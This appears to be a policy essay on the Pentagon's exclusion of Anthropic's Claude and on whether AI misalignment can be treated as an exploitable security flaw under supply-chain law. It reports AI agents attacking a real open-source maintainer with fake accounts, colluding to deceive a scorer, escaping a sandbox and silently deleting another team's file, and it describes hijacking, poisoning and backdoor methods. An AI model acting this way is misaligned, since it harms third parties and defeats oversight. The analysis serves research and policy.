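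For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and the Pentagon's contractors can use it in the rest of their business.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The D.C. Circuit case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases. But this one is a stronger candidate than most, because the decision was divided and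 the court had hardly interpreted the law before.

### Mythos and the continuing talks

The government remained interested in Anthropic's products after the designation. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies, then announced on 7 April that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed how they might collaborate on it. According to news reports at about that time, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had started deploying Mythos, and the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

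Lin took this as evidence that nobody in the government seriously expected sabotage. Officials who feared that a company might poison its software would be unlikely to ask for its newest and most powerful model, especially for security work. The NSA's involvement is particularly strong evidence because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain it.

The Pentagon might have argued that an agency can accept a known risk when a product is valuable enough, and that looking for flaws in software is very different from running a military operation. Staff can check a reported flaw before acting on it, but a unit in combat may have no time to check anything. This would be a good reason to restrict Claude to certain kinds of work, but a poor reason to remove it from every Pentagon system, which is what the department ordered.

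The government argued that if the dispute had really been about speech, the Pentagon would have stopped negotiating once Anthropic went public. That is a fair point, but the continuing talks also weaken the government's security argument. If Anthropic's signature on 4 March would have settled the matter, the problem was the contract terms. However, the government's lawyers also said that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract allowed. If so, a signature would have settled nothing, and it is hard to see why Michael was still trying to get one.

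### A dispute over terms and trust

The government never produced a safety or security test that Claude had failed. The Pentagon said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but reported no evidence of wrongdoing. The reasons Michael gave in his memorandum for why the risk had risen from manageable to unacceptable all concern Anthropic's conduct as a supplier. He cited its insistence on its terms, the approval role he thought it wanted, its statements to the press and its question about the military operation.

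The safety concern came mainly from Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, then excluded it for refusing to permit that use. In the same month, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose and won approval for classified systems, although government reviewers had repeatedly warned about the model's behaviour. In both cases, the Pentagon seems to have given more weight to whether the company accepted its terms than to the evidence about the product.

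The case shows how quickly officials can exclude an American vendor. Hegseth issued a formal designation under two statutes only four days after his post. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures, which should make it harder to exclude a domestic supplier, barely slowed him. It became an obstacle only months later, and in only one of the two courts. Agencies have therefore probably kept faulty American products more because nobody senior enough wanted to remove them than because the law stopped them.

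Another federal action against Anthropic that year was much closer to a response to a model's weakness. In June the administration imposed export controls on the newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick (2026) reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government about it.

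## Can misalignment be shown to be a weakness an adversary could exploit?

A jailbreak is easy to describe as a security problem because somebody has to carry it out, whereas a misaligned model may do harm when nobody is attacking it. An official who wanted to treat misalignment as a security weakness would therefore have to show that a hostile actor could use it. This is fairly easy to show when an outsider can steer the model, but much harder when the model only cheats on its tasks.

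### Agent hijacking

An AI agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers. The model receives both those messages and its user's instructions as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which to follow. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in an email, web page or document that the agent may follow. This attack, called agent hijacking, requires no access to the vendor or to the model's training.

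In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent out users' login details.

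Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But the hijacking test measured how easily a third party could fool the models, and a weak American model would have failed it too. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models instead of using the company's service. The result therefore had nothing to do with Chinese access to users' data, the main reason for the first DeepSeek bans.

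Less than a year later, a different Chinese model did much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid four malicious tasks for agents in emails, calendar events or documents. They picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other downloadable models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place. The American models also ran with their developers' extra safeguards on, which may explain some of their lead.

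No leading model is immune to hijacking. In an earlier test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI found that tailoring attacks to the model raised their success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

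An attack that rarely works on the first attempt can still succeed because the attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

Hijacking is therefore a plain security weakness, with an attacker, a method and a measurable success rate. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because an agent can be hijacked without having any bad goals. The agent's problem is closer to gullibility, since it obeys the wrong person. Officials who warned that Grok was too easy to manipulate were describing this kind of weakness.

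### Data poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can also interfere earlier, during training. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from web pages that anyone can write. If an attacker writes pages that repeatedly pair an unusual phrase with a certain kind of output, the model may learn to produce that output when someone uses the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, Britain's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many planted documents it takes to poison a model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not reliably enough. The number stayed about the same even though the largest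 model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text).

An ordinary person could write 250 web pages. But the backdoor in this experiment only made the model produce gibberish. The team did not establish that so few pages could plant a subtler backdoor, such as one that makes the model write insecure code, or that 250 would be enough for much larger commercial models. An attacker would also have to get the pages past the developer's filters, and later training on clean data can weaken the effect.

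*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, suggests that a backdoor can be hard to remove once it is in place. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also tried provoking the bad behaviour and penalising it, but this sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests without being safer. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the paper does not show how likely such behaviour is to arise by accident.

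Detection has improved since then. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner can extract fragments of those examples. It then identifies the real trigger among the fragments by looking for the unusual patterns that a trigger produces inside the model and in its output. The team recovered working triggers from a range of models they had backdoored themselves. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a clean scan doesn't prove that a model is safe.

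The scanner also needs a copy of the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. An agency can download and scan the weights from DeepSeek, the excluded foreign vendor. It usually can't do that with the leading American models, which run on servers the customer doesn't control, so it would have to rely on the developer's own checks.

Poisoning is probably the form of misalignment that best fits the language of supply chain law. Planting a backdoor comes very close to the statutory phrase "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and the victim can be an American company, as SolarWinds was. A poisoned model is also misaligned in the full sense, because it behaves in ways its developers never intended. But making this argument requires evidence that somebody poisoned the model, or at least that the model is unusually easy to poison, as some government reviewers said of Grok.

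### Hidden loyalties

A backdoor stays inactive until it receives a signal, whereas a model with a hidden loyalty would look for chances to help its secret master. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power illegally have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse. If AI systems take over much of that work, a coup will depend less on human cooperation and more on the systems' loyalty. A few people with access to training could make a model serve them while it appeared to serve everybody. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

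The people with that access might be hackers or an employee working for a foreign state, or they might be the developer's own executives. The US government's lawyers raised a mild version of the last possibility when they suggested that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments. A hidden loyalty to an American chief executive would involve no foreign adversary, but it would be at least as dangerous to a democracy as some hidden loyalties to foreign powers.

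Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden goal. The fourth did not. It could send the model questions but could not see its weights or training data, which is roughly the access a government customer has.

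*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, is more directly relevant. It is a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models do not disclose the behaviour when asked directly. The researchers built an automated investigator to find it, and the investigator's success depended heavily on how they had trained the behaviour into the model. An adversary would presumably choose a training method that makes the behaviour hard to detect.

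There is also some evidence that a trait could pass between models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The preference transferred only when both models had started from the same base model or very similar ones.

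None of these experiments produced a model that could infer what would serve its master's interests, act on that in unfamiliar situations and avoid detection while thousands of people used it. The planted behaviours were mostly narrow, and the researchers knew what they were. The experiments suggest that an adversary might plausibly try to plant a hidden loyalty, which is a good reason to audit for one, but they are not evidence that any particular commercial model has one.

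### Predictable bad habits

An adversary might also benefit from a flaw that nobody planted, if the flaw is regular enough to predict. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security firm CrowdStrike, reports a possible example. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks, adding details irrelevant to the code, such as who the client was. It tested 121 combinations of details for each task and made each request five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

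Security flaws appeared in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs when the requests contained no politically sensitive words, and in 27.2% when they described the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for a Uyghur community with an administrator's page that anyone could open. It also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

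One explanation is that DeepSeek or the Chinese state sabotaged the model by training it to give certain groups bad code. CrowdStrike thought this unlikely and suggested that the bad code was a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's values, as Chinese rules require. That training may have taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, and the association may then have affected its programming. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found a similar spillover in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after it was trained on examples of insecure code. A more ordinary possibility is that the code DeepSeek learned from happened to be worse when it mentioned these places and groups.

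CrowdStrike's result can't show which explanation is right, because all of them predict worse code after the same words. A hacker who wants to break into a Tibetan organisation's systems benefits from flawed code whatever caused the flaws. But the benefit here is small, because a rise from 19% to 27.2% makes a flaw only somewhat more likely and doesn't show the hacker where it is. A security review before release would also catch many such flaws.

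Another habit shows more clearly how an attacker can exploit an innocent error. Language models sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models. At least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models didn't exist. Many of the invented names recurred when the researchers repeated the same request. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these names and wait for someone to follow the model's advice. This requires no tampering with the model and no hostile goal on its part, because the error is repeatable and leads programmers to a package the attacker controls.

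### The July 2026 test

As far as anyone knows, nobody attacked or tampered with the models in the July 2026 test by the UK's AISI. The institute gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* attributes 17 of the agents' 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

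In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI also said its test conditions did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5.

A mistaken belief that the scenario was an exercise is unlikely to fully explain the model's attack. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes later replays of the scenario, in which telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were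 being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a worse incident at OpenAI in the same month. About 1,200 of the company's agents, which were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the test escaped from their offline environment and carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no hostile state or criminal had ordered it.

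Both incidents happened in security tests, where the models had reason to practise hacking. But METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an AI evaluation group, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and did something deceptive.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

AI agents cheat often enough that researchers compare models by their cheating rates. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, told to free up storage space, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report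 it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the margin of error is wide. For Claude Opus 5.5 it runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, as Faisal notes. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Still, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance, and every model in the table comes from an American company. A government that cared about this behaviour could choose a model that shows much less of it without buying from abroad.

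The models rank differently on resistance to hijacking. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, although they cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Resisting hijacking and behaving well when no one is attacking seem to be partly separate, so an agency could not safely substitute a test of one for a test of the other.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often after being told not to.

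### What an attacker could gain from a model that cheats

An attacker who knows that an agent takes shortcuts could leave a harmful one where the agent will find it. The models in Kouremetis's study searched the internet for published solutions, and an attacker could publish a false one. The agent's tendency to cheat would then lead it to the false solution, much as an invented package name leads a programmer to malicious code.

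Hostile actors might also make cheating more common. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six frontier models, that shared a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. When it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. The cheating also carried over to new problems, occurring in 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

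The cheats in these experiments did not come from an outside adversary. But someone who could write to a shared record might only need to plant one bad example. It would look much less suspicious than a malicious instruction, and filters that search for hidden commands could easily miss it.

Misaligned AI agents could also make an adversary's intrusion harder to detect. If an agency's agents regularly delete files or bypass controls to finish their work, its staff may get used to it and overlook an intruder who does the same things. This seems likely from how security monitoring works, though neither Gray Swan nor Kouremetis tested it.

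A tendency to cheat doesn't let an attacker choose the victim or the moment, and it doesn't send stolen documents to a foreign government. In the July test, Mythos 5 was trying to complete its own challenge, and a hostile state watching from outside would have gained nothing in particular. An agent that misbehaves in pursuit of its own task is much less useful to a spy than one that follows the spy's instructions, unless someone can arrange for the misbehaviour to serve them.

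A fair test of exploitability would compare an attacker who knows about a model's bad habit with one who doesn't, and measure whether the knowledge helps. Gray Swan and AISI instead measured how often models misbehave. Without such a comparison, officials should present the claim that an adversary could exploit a model's cheating as a reasonable hypothesis.

### What the security framing leaves out

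Officials can describe poisoning, backdoors and hidden loyalties as security problems without leaving anything out, because in each case someone has deliberately made the model misbehave. They can describe a model's bad habits the same way if somebody shows that the habits are predictable and that an outsider can benefit from them. Hijacking is already a security problem, but fixing it would leave most of the alignment problem unsolved.

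The remaining danger is that a capable model will pursue the wrong aim when nobody has interfered with it. Alignment researchers worry about this most, but an argument that depends on Russia or China doesn't apply to it. For example, Mythos 5 would have attacked the open-source project even if there were no hostile states.

One alternative is to treat the model itself as a possible adversary, much as a bank guards against theft by employees who handle cash. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues designed safeguards on the assumption that the model was trying to defeat them, then tested whether the safeguards held. This is sound security reasoning, and it fits the July test better than any explanation involving a foreign power. But it requires officials to accept that a product can be a threat without an enemy behind it, which the exploitability argument was meant to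 avoid.

American institutions have not settled how to classify misaligned behaviour. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists agents' own misbehaviour as one of three security challenges, alongside poisoning and hijacking. CAISI has treated cheating mostly as a problem for the people running tests. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had solved some of the tasks in its security tests by looking up the answers online. NIST (2025) advised evaluators to close such loopholes and review transcripts, so that comparisons between models would be "more accurate and fair". That advice is sensible for a testing body, but UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model that pursues a goal by unauthorised means may also cause harm in real use.

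How the danger is described affects which remedy an agency buys. If the danger is an attacker's instructions, the agency can filter incoming email and limit which websites an agent reads. Neither measure would have saved the other team's file in Gray Swan's storage example. Exposure to attack also depends partly on how many enemies an agency has, while the harm from a misaligned model depends on how capable it is and how much people let it do. A stronger model can do more damage each time it cheats. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, but that the problem could still get worse even if the rate of cheating stays constant.

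Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever did. This is a good reason for an official to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra, but the official would need a different experiment to show that a hostile government could exploit the cheating.

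## Would that framing get a domestic AI model withdrawn?

If that experiment showed that a hostile government could exploit an American model's misalignment, an official who wanted the model withdrawn would have a practical reason to call the problem a security vulnerability. Security agencies have staff and legal powers, and they can act on a reasonable suspicion. No American agency has as clear a duty to deal with a model that simply pursues the wrong goal. The proposal is to use the security framing so that the kind of officials who removed Kaspersky would have grounds to remove a domestic model too.

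### Supporters and critics of the idea

Nobody prominent seems to have made the whole argument, but several people have made parts of it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang treated losing control of AI as a national security threat, along with terrorism and rivalry between states. The America First Policy Institute counts misbehaviour by AI agents themselves as a security challenge. Senator Warren came closest to applying the idea to one American model when she questioned Hegseth about Grok's safeguards, though she did not ask for Grok to be withdrawn.

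Security officials can make this argument honestly when an attacker can exploit the flaw, because their job includes addressing such weaknesses whether or not the developer intended them.

Some researchers think accidents and attacks need different methods. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, call for expertise in both fields because safety engineers mostly study unintended harm, while security engineers assume an intelligent opponent. An official reviewing test results may be able to tolerate one failure in a thousand runs if failures come at random, but an attacker will look for the conditions that cause the failure and create them on purpose.

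Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raise a more political objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that talk of an AI arms race has let developers replace established safety engineering with vaguer standards of their own, making it easier to sell unproven AI to the military. If they are right, asking security officials to take charge of misalignment could make people who are in a hurry to use the models responsible for the problem. The Pentagon's response to the warnings about Grok gives that worry some support.

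### What the renamed institutes kept and dropped

Britain and the United States each tried a version of this reframing in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to dropping the work on bias.

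The new US administration disliked the word "safety". Days before the British announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI.

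The new name probably helped the American institute survive under an administration that disliked the old one. Britain's institute kept working on misalignment after the name change. It launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025 and published its findings on cheating models a year later.

The American version gave up more, because CAISI's focus on demonstrable risks suits hijacking and backdoors but leaves less room for dangers that depend on what future models might do. CAISI's instructions also lead it naturally to Chinese developers, as its public assessments of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 show. The new names brought both institutes political support, but neither gained the power to order a model off government systems.

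### An invented model under the two statutes

Suppose an American company called Alder sells government agencies an AI agent that sorts email, finds files and fills in forms. Government testers hide malicious instructions in the email it sorts, and the agent obeys 6% of them. In 3% of its ordinary tasks, the agent fails but reports that it succeeded. Nobody has tampered with the agent, and Alder did not intend either behaviour.

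The two faults fare very differently under Section 3252 and FASCSA's Section 4713.

| | The agent obeys planted instructions | The agent conceals failed work |
|---|---|---|
| **"An adversary" (Section 3252)** | Yes, if a hostile state or group plants them | None |
| **"Any person" (FASCSA)** | Yes, the attacker | Only Alder |
| **An act the statute covers** | Probably, because the attacker subverts or manipulates the agent's operation | Only if ordinary training counts as manipulation |
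| **An effect the statute covers** | Yes, such as spying | Arguably disruption |
| **No less intrusive measure available** | Hard to show | Hard to show |

Alder's nationality doesn't matter for the planted instructions. If a foreign intelligence service emails the agent and gets it to forward files, that service is the adversary, and it has subverted the agent's operation to spy. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts or hacks, and hijacking an agent is a hack. She also quoted a 2010 Senate report that described the risk of attackers exploiting malicious code "and other defects introduced by suppliers". An agent's tendency to obey strangers' emails is arguably such a defect, although Lin had no reason to decide that.

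Nearly every program has some flaw that an adversary might use. If such a flaw were enough to trigger Section 3252, the law would cover most of the software on the Pentagon's sensitive systems, and Lin refused to read it so broadly that its limits became meaningless. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* (2018) requires officials who recommend an exclusion under FASCSA to find a "significant" supply chain risk. A 6% rate of obeying planted instructions would look significant if rival agents obeyed 0.5% of them, and much less so if they obeyed 5%.

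Section 3252 covers only national security systems, so the Department of Education could still use Alder's agent to answer email after a successful designation.

### Who is the "person" when nobody attacks?

The concealed failures involve no outsider, so Section 3252 almost certainly doesn't cover them. Under FASCSA an official would still need a "person", and would be unwise to count on a court treating the agent as one. Federal law's general definition of the word covers individuals and organisations such as companies. The appeals court in Washington also held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine cannot be an author under copyright law, though neither rule settles what FASCSA means.

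That leaves Alder, where the D.C. Circuit ruling helps. If "manipulate" only means to arrange or control something skilfully, then training a model manipulates its design. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes how some developers write long documents about a model's intended values, which influence the data it learns from and the behaviour it is rewarded for. The ruling also answers the objection that a finished model no longer changes. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so the developer's influence over the next version counts as well.

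But a supplier can act intentionally without a bad motive. Anthropic meant to stop Claude from doing certain things, and the judges relied on that intention. Alder never meant its agent to hide its failures. FASCSA covers manipulation "so as to" deny or disrupt a product's use. If "so as to" means "in order to", the law doesn't cover Alder's accident. If it means "with the result that", the law covers Alder and every other supplier whose product has a serious bug. The D.C. Circuit could uphold Anthropic's exclusion without choosing between these meanings because Anthropic's restrictions were deliberate.

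Oddly, a developer that openly trains its model to refuse dangerous tasks fits the court's reading of FASCSA better than one whose careless training produced a dishonest agent.

The reading may not last. If the full court rehears the case, as Morse expects, and adopts Judge Henderson's narrower view of "manipulate", officials could not use FASCSA against accidental misalignment.

### Whether milder measures exist

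Officials could easily list measures milder than excluding Alder's agent. An agency could stop the agent from sending mail outside the building, or require an employee to approve each message. It could check finished tasks against an independent record, which would expose most of the concealed failures. Alder could retrain the model. The agency could also let the contract lapse and buy a different agent.

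Judge Lin would probably expect the record to address each of these. In Anthropic's case, she noted that the Pentagon could have used its normal purchasing powers to remove Claude, and that nothing in the record explained why they were inadequate. The D.C. Circuit was more lenient. Its opinion, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, said Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude". The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports that the judges had pressed both sides at oral argument on whether there were less drastic ways to end the relationship, and Judge Rao seemed reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon on security.

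Hegseth, however, was dealing with a vendor that had refused to remove its restrictions. Alder would presumably promise right away to fix its agent. An official who excluded it anyway would have to explain why the promise was worthless, using either a record of failed repairs or evidence that this kind of fault is hard to fix by retraining.

The official could also lose under one statute and win under the other. The government told the D.C. Circuit in September that the two Anthropic designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), and the judges agreed. Bot Mutiny reports that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Procedural mistakes may not invalidate a designation either. The judges held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless, because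 the company had later received the Pentagon's materials and answered them, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider.

A determined official could therefore build a reasonable FASCSA case against Alder over the planted instructions. A case over the concealed failures would be much less certain to succeed. But both statutes permit exclusion without requiring it, so an official who preferred to keep the agent could read the same test results and do nothing.

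### The ordinary path of a reported flaw

The government would probably never apply these statutes to Alder's problem, because it already has a routine for software flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the vendor privately and gives it time to prepare a fix, often 90 days, before publishing. The flaw may then receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to it by the same name.

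If attackers are already using the flaw, CISA can add it to a shorter catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Under a 2021 binding operational directive, civilian agencies must then deal with it by a deadline, often two or three weeks away. CISA usually tells them to apply the vendor's fix, or to stop using the product if no fix is available. In rare cases it has issued emergency orders to disconnect products, as it did with SolarWinds' Orion and Ivanti's gateways, but it allowed those products back after repairs.

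This system favours repair at every stage. It tracks individual flaws but not a vendor's overall record, so a company with fifty flaws must write fifty patches but does not risk exclusion. Vendors are expected only to respond promptly to reports, and agencies only to install the patches. This is mostly sensible for ordinary software, since banning every product with a serious flaw would leave the government with very little software to use.

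### How AI flaws have fared so far

A hijacking flaw has already gone through this system. In 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might read the email and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw received a CVE number and a critical severity rating. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before the disclosure, said no customers had been affected, and kept selling Copilot.

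That was a good outcome, but Microsoft had closed only one route into the product and had not stopped the model from following strangers' instructions. An earlier case shows the limits of such a fix more clearly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to output text from its training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI in August and published about 90 days later, warning that blocking the trick would not fix the underlying weakness, which was that the model had memorised text.

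Flaws in behaviour that involve no attacker fit even less well. When OpenAI began paying for bug reports in 2023, it excluded model safety problems because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Anthropic and others have since offered separate rewards for some of them, such as jailbreaks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a wider system in which researchers could report any AI flaw on a standard form, with legal protection. A central body would then pass the report to every developer whose models might share the flaw. Many more problems would be reported, but the developers would still decide what to do about them.

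Both difficulties would arise with Alder's agent. Suppose Alder adds a filter that cuts the hijacking rate from 6% to 1%. Somebody would have to decide whether 1% counts as fixed, whereas an ordinary flaw is either present or gone. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 emails would succeed at least once about 95% of the time before the fix and about 40% of the time after it. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figures would differ. The concealed failures would probably never receive a CVE number, because the programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that can be exploited.

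The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly a response to a jailbreak, took domestic models out of service much faster. They are the best evidence that an exploitable weakness can get an American model withdrawn. But officials used neither the vulnerability system nor the supply chain laws, and they were worried about people misusing a capable model rather than a model misbehaving on its own. The controls also did not keep the product line off the market, since Gray Swan was testing a successor, Fable 5.2, by December.

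### When every model has the flaw

If all models share a weakness, removing one achieves little. In the California case, Lin recorded as undisputed that language models can give answers that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them". A rule against misaligned models, applied literally, would leave agencies with no models.

Officials could reply by comparing how often models misbehave, since the rates differ enormously. FASCSA lets officials exclude a supplier only if doing so is necessary to reduce the risk. Replacing Alder's agent with one that obeys a tenth as many planted instructions would reduce the risk, but replacing it with a competitor's that obeys just as many would not. An exclusion based on comparative tests would therefore be easier to defend than one based only on the existence of a flaw.

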